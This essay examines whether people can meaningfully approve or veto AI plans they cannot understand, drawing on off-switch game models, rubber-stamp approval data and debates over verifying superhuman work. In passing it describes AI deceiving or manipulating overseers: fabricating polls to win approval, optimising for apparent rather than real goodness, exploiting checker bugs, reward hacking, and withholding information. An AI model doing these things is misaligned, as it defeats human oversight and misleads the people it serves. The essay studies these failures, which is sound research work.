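# Can people rule on value questions whose stakes they cannot understand?

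## What does it mean to rule on a value question one does not understand?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with what people value, so any approach to it needs an account of where those values come from. A developer can write them down before the system runs, as a score to maximise or a list of principles to follow. Or the developer can leave them partly open and have the system ask people whenever it meets a value question that nobody has answered yet. Asking keeps people in charge, at least formally, but a very capable system may ask about plans they cannot understand.

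Politicians have begun to make promises that depend on solving this problem. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, proposes four international guardrails, the first of which is that AI should do what people want of it, and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Stepping in mostly requires power, but telling when AI is going wrong requires understanding, and it is much less clear how anyone could guarantee that.

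### Why ask people instead of fixing an objective?

The main argument against fixing an objective in advance is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it is strongly optimised. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how this usually happens in AI training. Early on, high scores go with real quality, but harder optimisation then pushes the system towards unusual outputs, where superficial features dominate the score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which the outputs rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so they score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The least acceptable output scores highest, but it appeared only 2% of the time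 before optimisation, so anyone checking the score against typical outputs would have found it informative. The same can happen in real training runs. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the training score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, while the measure of what the researchers actually wanted stayed flat near zero.

Better scores than those might also fail. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise the features in its objective only by reducing the ones left out. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, pursuing any fixed objective of this kind eventually makes the person worse off without limit. (The conditions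 are roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and that a neglected feature can fall far enough.) In one example, the designer of a content recommender cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but puts only the first two in the objective. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops, eventually turning negative whichever pair of features the designer picks.

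The same model also gives a reason to ask people repeatedly. Suppose the person looks at the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new objective each time, built from the features that currently matter most to them. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, each round leaves the person better off until no feature matters more than the others. (Without the no-waste assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off immediately.) But the person in this model sees the state of the world perfectly and knows how much each feature is worth, so the result supports repeated asking only when people understand what they are looking at.

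A third option, besides fixing an AI's values and asking people about them, is to let the AI update its own values. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, distinguishes static targets, which people set once, from "semi-static" ones, where people choose a procedure once and the AI then updates its values by that procedure forever. Fully dynamic targets keep people continuously in control. The best-known semi-static proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew what it knew and could think as fast. People would not have to understand the stakes themselves, but they could not easily tell a correct extrapolation from a self-serving one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a hypothetical AI that designs a city with identical neighbourhoods,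 knows that most people would dislike it, believes they would agree "if they knew better", and fabricates polls to get the plan through. More generally, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, suggest that an AI may become good at predicting what people want, but probably cannot work this out in completely new situations without consulting them.

### Rulings and rubber stamps

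A *value question* is a question about what is better or permissible, which more facts alone would not settle. Two people who agree on the facts about a dam, such as how much water it would hold, can still disagree about whether its electricity is worth flooding a valley. A *ruling* is a person's or group's answer to a value question, which a system then treats as binding. *Deferral* means that a system refers a value question to people and acts on their ruling.

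A *rubber stamp* is an approval that people would have given whether the plan was good or bad. A committee that studies a proposal for a month has still given a rubber stamp if it would also have passed a harmful version. This is true even if the plan is excellent. A high approval rate does not by itself show that approvals are rubber stamps, since good plans deserve approval.

A *comprehension gap* is the difference between what people would need to understand to rule soundly and what they do understand. This gap turns careful people into rubber stamps. A sound ruling usually requires understanding far less than the whole plan. Someone ruling on the dam has to know which villages will be flooded, but not the shape of the turbine blades.

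### One proposal, four gaps

Suppose a system far better than any human at biology and medicine proposes a treatment programme for everyone who wants it, and asks people whether the programme should go ahead. The treatment would add two centuries of healthy life. It would also gradually change how people remember and form attachments, in ways that no existing word describes. Suppose too that the system is honest and has no aim of its own in the matter, so any remaining problem is one of comprehension.

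Their lack of understanding is partly due to ordinary **missing facts**. They do not know how often the treatment fails, whether someone can stop halfway, or whether the changes pass to children. The system can fix this by telling them, but only where the information exists, and some of it may not. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that designs a new compound with destructive properties it did not foresee. Questioning the AI would not reveal those properties, because someone would first have to discover them through investigation.

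Other **consequences are too long or intricate to follow**. Two extra centuries of life would affect inheritance, marriage, prison sentences and how long a bad ruler can last, and each of these would affect the others. The system's forecast might have a million steps, each clear on its own, and more information would only give people more to follow. Shah and colleagues compare this to a human overseer trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The rules are short and the whole board is visible, but the overseer still cannot tell whether the move is good. Selecting information better can narrow this gap in understanding, but the ruling then depends on whoever selected it.

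The changes to memory and attachment raise a different problem, **missing concepts**. The system might say that people would come to remember "less like a record" or to love "more widely", and both phrases might be wrong even if they were the closest available. AI systems may well have concepts that people lack. Shah and colleagues write that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has "an intuitive understanding of proteins that far exceeds that of any human". *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) states the difficulty mathematically. If a person correctly understands only some of the things a system might do and gives feedback on those, that feedback determines how the person would value everything else only if the features of every other behaviour are weighted sums of features found in the behaviours the person understands. People could in principle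 work out the value of the new form of attachment from what they already know if it were a blend of friendship and kinship, but not if it were unlike any blend of familiar things.

The same work describes a remedy. In its model, translating the system's concepts into the person's own removes the ambiguity. Such a translation may not exist for a given concept, however, and the long-life programme is described in a way that rules out a short one. Giving the person more facts in their old vocabulary will not solve this problem. Teaching them new concepts might, though people can perhaps acquire some concepts only by living with the thing in question.

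Finally, there are **values not yet formed**. Someone could have every fact, a forecast they could follow and all the right concepts, and still have no view on whether the new attachments were worth having, because nobody has ever had occasion to care about them. Juggins expects this to be common. He points to how much manners have changed since Jane Austen's England, and thinks people's values will also change after superhuman AI. More information would not help, because the person has yet to develop the relevant attitude. In the long-life case, the people who eventually develop it will do so with the altered memories and attachments that the ruling was about.

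Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a demanding standard for closing the gaps, which they call *informed oversight*. It requires that the overseers know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and that they always correctly endorse its outputs. Meeting both conditions would be enough to rule out misalignment, which they define as harm that an AI does knowingly and against its developers' intent. They use "knew" broadly, to include habits that the system acquired in training and could not put into words. The first condition covers missing facts, but only those the system has. If knowing something includes grasping it, the condition also covers long consequences and missing concepts. The second condition assumes that there is a correct verdict for the overseers to reach. That assumption is reasonable for computer code with a hidden flaw, but much less so for the long-life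 programme, where people may not yet have the values that would make one verdict correct.

Nobody can meet this standard today for a system much more capable than its overseers. Shah and colleagues say they do not know whether the approach will work in practice, and they allow that in pessimistic scenarios no one can effectively oversee a superhuman system. But they claim only that the two conditions are sufficient, so a ruling that falls short of informed oversight could still be worth something. People disagree a good deal about how much.

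### Two starting views

On one view, people are the authority on what they prefer, and they can be in control without following the details. Jain and colleagues argue for the first part, saying that human preferences are an area where humans are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI. The idea is that an AI can know more than a person about proteins but has no independent standard for correcting that person about what they want. This claim doesn't rest on a general faith in human judgement, since they make it while discussing a fact-checking experiment in which their AI beat individual human raters by 87.7% to 75.1%. The experiment did not test the claim, which is only an argument.

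Juggins's later essay *What Success Might Look Like* states the second half most fully. Alice runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, works at a level she cannot comprehend. Each morning a copy of it presents the company's work to her in models she can explore and question, until they arrive at a few decisions for her to make. She is like a consumer who does not know how to build the products she uses but can often tell when one is broken. She needs to know only how the AI's actions affect the things she recognises. Where even that is too hard, she and the AI have to reshape the problem until she can engage with it. This assumes that most value questions reduce to tradeoffs between familiar things. People already deal with surgeons and engineers in much the same way, and a patient who refuses an operation still seems to exercise some control.

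The opposing view is that people do not control what they approve without understanding. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". EU law already contains a similar idea. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), its rules for high-risk AI require that an overseer have the power to stop or override the system and also "epistemic access", meaning enough understanding to make an informed decision. An overseer without that understanding can stop the system but has no way of knowing when to do so.

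Alice's situation provides some of the best support for this side. Juggins grants that a human reviewer would not catch an AI intent on deceiving him, and relies on other AIs to catch it. He also grants that Alice could stop trying and everything would still go fine for a long time. During that time her approvals would be rubber stamps, and she would see no sign of it.

Both sides accept partial understanding. Defenders of the first view want Alice to understand whatever directly affects people, and the European rules call for understanding a system's limitations, though not all its details. The two sides disagree about whether the part people can understand is the part the ruling depends on. Appealing to "by definition" does not settle this, because a ruling on a plan combines a preference with a belief about what the plan would do, and people are authorities by definition only on the preference.

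The first view looks right for the dam, because people know what a valley is and can say what losing it would mean to them. The long-life programme is harder. A person following Alice's method would ask about things they recognise, such as whether they will still know their daughter in a hundred and fifty years or miss their husband after he dies. But knowing and missing are among the things the programme changes, so the system could truthfully answer yes to both questions and still leave the person with a false idea of what they had agreed to.

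## When does human approval become a rubber stamp?

Someone ruling on the long-life programme would approve or refuse a plan whose effects they can barely describe. Their ruling helps only if they are more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one. Researchers who study AI shutdown have a simple model for calculating the value of such a veto.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with one plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell a person the plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The plan is worth some amount U to the person, possibly negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what U is.

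If the person knows U, the plan's value to them, and acts on it, the robot never does worse by waiting for their approval. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to U being +3 or −1. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 1.5, because the person would veto the plan in the bad case, for a value of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse, whatever probabilities the robot assigns to U, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. Free information never hurts a rational decision-maker for the same reason.

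This argument needs a person who can tell good plans from bad ones. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, the paper notes, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". To cover cases in between, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs at random, mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best option, is then

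σ² × r − |μ| × c

where r is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. For the toddler, r is close to zero, since the toddler would press the button about as often on a safe drive as on a dangerous one. Every press then mostly costs a trip to school. As the person errs more, the gain shrinks and eventually turns negative, at which point a robot that cares only about the person should stop asking.

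A robot has more reason to ask when it is more uncertain, but designers can't simply make it more uncertain. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants will ask more often and produce less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that bell-curve beliefs and this particular pattern of error are typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's best choice for any belief and any kind of error, so the general approach doesn't depend on those assumptions.

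The toddler reasons poorly, but an adult ruling on the long-life programme might reason well and still lack most of the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving each side only part of the information. In its main example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. Matching code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails gracefully (−1), while new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5).

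If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the AI sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI has no goal except hers.

Garber and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without losing anything. If the AI knows everything the person knows, it need never defer. Between these extremes, better information can have odd effects. In a variant with three operating systems, telling the woman her exact version makes the AI ask *less* often, because asking now works best as a hint about which code she is looking at. And if people ignore such hints, giving them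 more information can lower the total payoff, so even a well-meaning AI could have a reason to keep them less informed. (All of this assumes that asking is free and happens only once.)

For value questions, this model gives a fairly clear reason to keep asking people. They know things about their own preferences that they cannot fully pass on, so even a system that forecasts consequences far better than they do lacks some of what they know. But this reason is weaker when their preferences are less relevant or less well formed. For example, someone with no view yet on the new kind of attachment in the long-life programme has little private information to contribute.

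### A careful judge who approves almost everything

An example shows how quickly a ruling loses its value as the judge understands less. Suppose the value of a system's plans follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so about 69% of plans are good. A vetoed plan produces 0. If the system acts without asking, it produces an average of 1 per plan.

Before ruling, a judge sees a signal equal to the plan's true value plus random error. The correlation between signal and value measures how well the judge understands the plan. At a correlation of 1, the judge sees the value exactly, while at 0.2 the signal accounts for only 4% of the variation in value.

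A *careful* judge combines the signal with the knowledge that plans are worth 1 on average, and approves if the resulting estimate is positive. A *face-value* judge approves whenever the signal itself is positive. The table shows how often each judge approves and how much their rulings add per plan, compared with letting the system act without asking.

| Correlation of signal with value | Careful judge approves | Careful judge adds | Face-value judge approves | Face-value judge adds |
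|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | +0.40 | 69% | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | 84% | +0.08 | 60% | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | 99.4% | +0.001 | 54% | −0.30 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the careful judge is right to approve nearly everything. Signals vary so much (with a standard deviation of 10) that she should move her estimate by only 0.04 for each point of signal, and she refuses only when the signal falls below −24. She would approve a terrible plan, worth −5, about 97% of the time. A judge who understands very little can therefore be nearly a rubber stamp without making a mistake.

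The face-value judge rejects so many good plans that people would be better off with no judge at all. Yet he looks more independent than the careful judge, because he refuses almost half of what he sees, and an auditor might mistake this for real scrutiny. The careful judge needs a better signal. Telling her to try harder or refuse more often would push her towards his results.

Her approach depends heavily on the starting estimate that plans are worth 1 on average. Relying on this estimate is reasonable if it comes from a long record of similar plans whose results people have checked for themselves. She has less reason to rely on it if it comes from the system proposing the plans.

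Suppose the system reports that its plans are worth 1 on average when they are actually worth −1. The careful judge with a correlation of 0.2 believes the report and approves 98.9% of the plans. People lose 0.98 per plan, almost as much as if every plan had gone ahead without review. They would have lost nothing if she had refused them all. At a correlation of 0.5, she approves 69% and they lose 0.34 per plan. Only the judge who sees values exactly is unaffected by the false report. She approves 31% of the plans, and people gain 0.40 per plan. When the plans go from mostly good to mostly bad, the approval rate of the judge with a correlation of 0.2 falls only from 99.4% to 98.9%, so someone monitoring her approvals would have great difficulty telling whether the plans were mostly good or mostly bad.

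This can happen even if the system isn't lying. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* points out that when evaluators can't fully understand what a system does, training on their feedback can reward what they believe is good, possibly at the expense of what is good. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system trained this way might sincerely overestimate the value of its own plans. People can check whether a robot hand is holding a ball, but nobody has lived the two extra centuries that the long-life programme offers, so there would be no record to check the system's estimate against.

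### Approval rates in the field

The American insurer Cigna's reviews of claims are an extreme example. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that for certain claims, Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and to flag mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit", a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months of 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that pace.

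Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, who helped create the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended this as efficient. In his view, the list identified claims that Cigna already had the right to deny.

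This is the careful judge's argument again, that opening the file adds almost nothing if the list is good enough. The list may have been good enough for many of the claims, and ProPublica's figures do not show how many denials were wrong. But Cigna wrote the list and saved money whenever the list led to a denial. Appeals are the usual check on a bad list, and Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal. One man who persisted over a $350 blood test won when an outside doctor read his records and found the test medically necessary.

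The Cigna doctors were surely capable of judging a vitamin D test. They became rubber stamps because the process never showed them the relevant facts, so this case is weak evidence about people who look at the facts but don't understand them. It does show that a legal requirement for expert approval can stay formally in force for more than a decade while the experts use almost none of their expertise.

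Software developers face a similar choice many times a day, because coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) often ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading, but it grants that most of the commands are probably safe, which could also explain the high rate. We can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is right.

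A better test is to show people something they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after fifty or more requests. The late approval rate of around 95% is close to the 97% rate at which real users approve ordinary requests.

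The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may well do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was announcing an automated check to replace most of these requests. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the drop over a session is hard to attribute to a lack of skill, since the testers presumably understood commands as well at the fiftieth request as at the first but had stopped looking at them.

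Users reject plans more often than commands, turning down 39% of those the same agent presents for approval. They may think harder about plans, which are closer to what they want from the agent, or the agent's plans may be worse than its commands. Rejecting more often isn't the same as judging well, as the face-value judge shows, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were bad. Still, the higher rate suggests that people who approve small steps almost automatically can stay engaged when the question is about the overall direction.

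Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each action, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. That is probably a better use of limited attention than approving every action, but it catches only problems that look unusual to the person watching.

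### Checkpoints and comprehension requirements

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that much of what passes for human oversight is "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". A checkpoint stops a process until someone approves it. Under a comprehension requirement, the approver must also understand something specific about what they are approving. A patient can pass a checkpoint by signing a consent form unread, and Cigna's doctors passed a checkpoint thousands of times a day.

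Laws on automated decisions have mostly created human checkpoints. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can satisfy by having a person click a button. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm. Only seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines this precisely, but together they suggest that overseers should have the authority and competence to override the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

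Green's main objection is that people do all of these badly. Police in London who were supervising a facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the recommendations of risk-assessment software, but typically to detain people the software recommended releasing, and more often when the defendant is Black. Green also sees little benefit in explaining the algorithm's reasoning, since in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

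The evidence about judges is harder to interpret where a decision involves values. A judge who detains more people than the software recommends may be misjudging the risk, or may put more weight on public safety than the software's designers did. Calling every such override an error would assume that the designers had already settled how much weight public safety should get. This defence does not cover judges who treat Black and white defendants with the same risk score differently, or the London police, who were wrong about a matter of fact.

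Under some of the guidance Green reviews, which is meant to prevent rubber-stamping, regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if officials agree with it too often. The worked example suggests this is a poor test, because it would fail the careful judge with the weak signal and pass the face-value judge, who does far more damage. An official who knew about the rule could also satisfy it by refusing cases at random.

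Green also worries that a nominal human check makes weak systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to the people operating them. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. Green would instead require an agency to publish evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that its staff can oversee it as proposed, and then win public approval before using it. Someone would then at least have to find out whether the overseers can tell good outputs from bad, though this wouldn't improve anyone's understanding of the stakes.

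The European Union's AI Act goes further than most of these policies. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be in a position to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to overrely on its output
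- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The last two of these describe a checkpoint, and the others come closer to requiring comprehension. None of them applies yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the EU has delayed its duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents, which are meant to work largely without people.

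Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that the Act assumes oversight will be effective without giving evidence. In their account, oversight depends on being able to detect failures, and a person who only approves a predetermined decision supplies "a veneer of human oversight". Article 14 is also limited on value questions because it mostly asks overseers to understand the *system*. Someone overseeing the long-life programme might know exactly how reliable the system's forecasts were and where they tended to fail, and still have no idea what the new form of attachment would be like.

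Lumbroso proposes that every important decision come with a condition that would have reversed it, in a form that an outsider can test. The person giving the reason might make up the condition, but a made-up condition can fail a test, whereas an outsider has nothing to check if there is no condition. Lumbroso has software projects in mind, but the requirement is easy to apply to the dam. A council might approve the dam and record that it would have refused if more than two villages had been in the way, which anyone can check. For the long-life programme, someone might write that they would refuse if people stopped loving their children. But to test this, an outsider would have to decide whether the altered attachment still counts as love, which is most of what the person was unable to judge.

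## Can people judge a plan they could not have made?

A council can check how many villages a dam would flood without knowing how to build the dam. AI researchers disagree about whether people could check the plans of a system far more capable than they are. Some think such plans are uncheckable almost by definition. Others point out that people routinely judge work they could not have done.

### Yudkowsky's argument

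Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, makes the pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published it. Much of the list is about deceptive AI, but items 28 to 30 mostly apply to an honest system too.

A more capable AI can search through options that people would never consider, so they probably can't review everything it examined or foresee everything its proposal would do. They may still be able to check the result, just as someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one.

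Unlike a finished sudoku, though, a plan has effects that aren't on the page. Yudkowsky argues that people can't tell by inspecting an AI's outputs whether the consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on the real world, which is huge and only partly known. The same is true of ordinary human inventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could give it to patients and see what happened. So this argument rules out judging a plan by inspection alone, and it matters most when nobody can try the plan first. Yudkowsky thinks the most important plans are like this, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

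Finally, he argues that any plan people could not already carry out must rely on something the AI worked out and they did not, so their knowledge is too limited to predict all the plan's results. He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they have never heard of.

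He concludes that humans cannot check any "pivotal" output, meaning one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. His reasons apply equally to the long-life programme, though it is not pivotal in this sense.

The weakest step in the argument is from "people can't predict all the results" to "people can't tell whether the results are good". A thirteenth-century visitor could learn that an air conditioner cools the room by standing in front of it, but they would not learn that its refrigerant damages the ozone layer, which took twentieth-century chemists decades to notice. To rule well, people need to know only the effects that would change their verdict, but it is hard to identify those effects without a fair idea of the rest.

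### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they could not have come up with. A client can judge software by using it, asking for explanations and having the programmer write good tests. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains the evidence far more easily than they could have invented the theory. Christiano thinks the same is true of philosophy papers, though he grants that the evidence there is less objective.

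Several of Christiano's examples involve more than reading a proposal. The client runs the software, and the physicist can compare the theory with experiments. These examples are good evidence that people can judge things they can try out, but weaker evidence that they can judge plans they have to approve in advance. Christiano also doubts that any single act has to be pivotal. If he is right, people could approve smaller steps and learn from the results.

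He has an answer to the worry about plans that only look good, too. Someone who tries their hardest to make computer hardware that people will *think* is useful will usually end up making useful hardware. A convincing fake is possible but harder to make, and recognising a good argument that it is fake should be easier than making it. (This is part of the case for having AI systems criticise or debate each other's work.)

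John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is completely wrong about this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the things in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them closely, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He missed these flaws because he didn't know what to look for. Other buyers miss them too, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

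Wentworth expects this, but not on the basis of a survey of household goods. One reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features, not defects. Wentworth's position doesn't require most goods to be bad, though. He could not build a refrigerator, so checking one is certainly easier for him than making one, but he might still buy a bad one. For rulings, whether checking is easy enough for people to catch the serious defects matters more than whether it is easier than producing.

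Wentworth would recognise most of these household flaws as soon as someone pointed them out. The long-life programme might have some flaws like these, such as a rule in the small print that nobody can stop treatment halfway. A good adviser could fix that problem. It is much harder to see what an adviser could point to if the flaw were in the new form of attachment.

### Siren worlds

In his remark about hardware, Christiano assumes that the easiest way to look good is to be good. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a thought experiment about what happens when that assumption is false.

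Suppose engineers have confined a superintelligent AI, which is secretly evil, to a single task. It designs possible futures and shows them to people, along with a reliable way of bringing each one about. It has to do this honestly, so it can only choose which futures to show. It will choose a *siren world*, a future that people find irresistible but that contains as much hidden suffering as possible. Even if people can inspect this future for as long as they like, the values, questions and measurements they use are far simpler than an entire future, which leaves a lot of room to hide things. The AI could even choose a world that seems to resolve all their doubts, so that the longer they look, the better they feel they understand their own values.

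Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. The siren world is still a possible future, so a program that searched all possible futures for the one people would rate highest could find it, even if no one intended harm.

Even if good futures outnumber siren worlds, because hiding misery takes effort, Armstrong argues that the search would still favour *marketing worlds*, where everything goes into seeming good. People in a good future would put much of their effort into things other than impressing an observer. He imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a scale that both of them know. One has a population of free and happy people, while the other has lifelike puppets that it can make do anything that raises the score. The puppets will probably score higher. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with human inspection as the measure. Adding more checks doesn't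 solve the problem, because the search then favours futures that pass those checks as well.

Armstrong therefore prefers to search less. Siren and marketing worlds are rare, so picking at random among the futures that people find acceptable, or taking the first acceptable one, will probably lead to a decent result. Picking the best of a thousand random futures is also fairly safe, but probably none of the thousand is any good. He guesses that finding good ones would take at least a trillion, and the danger grows with the number searched. His way around this is to consider only realistic options. Twenty-five important yes-or-no decisions produce 2²⁵ possible futures, or about 34 million. That is few enough that a marketing world is unlikely, and since the decisions matter, some of the outcomes should be good. (This fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that itself optimises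 for human approval.)

The argument shows only that the top-rated future's rating would be poor evidence that it was good, not that the future would be terrible. It is also compatible with what Christiano says about hardware, since a firm trying to impress its customers searches far less thoroughly than a program that can examine every possible future. Real systems fall in between, and how misleading their best-rated plans are will depend on how many plans the systems compare and how badly people misjudge those plans.

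Even the honest system in the long-life example could produce something like a marketing world. Suppose it drafts a million versions of the programme and proposes the one it predicts people will approve most readily. A version that changed people too slowly for anyone to notice might easily win approval. It would be safer for the system to choose the version it believes is best for people and then ask them about it, but this helps only if its idea of what is best isn't itself based on predicting approval.

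### A proof that nobody could read

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted the result of an AI's work that was far beyond what any of them could follow, and they were right to. The result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A version in ordinary mathematical prose runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge first gave the figure as 250,000, which he later said was a joke.)

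Mathematicians usually take months to check a proof of something as important as the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). This time, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

They could do this because people needed to understand only the statement, which is short. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. According to the hypothesis, whenever the output is zero, the input is either a negative even integer or a number whose real part is 1/2. This takes two lines of Lean once someone has defined the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll described their work on the definitions and the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before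 the proof existed. The statement is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully.

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an online map of the proof's 175,187 files, shows that just two contain all the claims being proved. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

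The other 175,185 files could be left to a **mechanical checker**, a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. This requires no understanding of the argument, and the program can be small even when the proof is enormous. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and that one checker, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

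A checker is only useful if people have reason to trust it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that he created the checker con-leche after AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean and similar programs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Con-leche comes with a mathematical proof that, given the standard axioms of set theory, it can never accept a false proof. Independent checking also gave people reason to trust the results. Sutherland ran his checks using Claude, which had helped write the proof he was checking, and this would have been a concern if nobody else had checked. But dozens of people compiled the code themselves, and third parties had written several of the checkers.

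The worry about bugs is a version of Armstrong's. An AI that searches hard for anything that passes a test may find something incorrect that passes. The search was harmless here because a false proof can't pass a sound checker. Human reviewers are less reliable, even with proofs they can read. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before someone refuted it.

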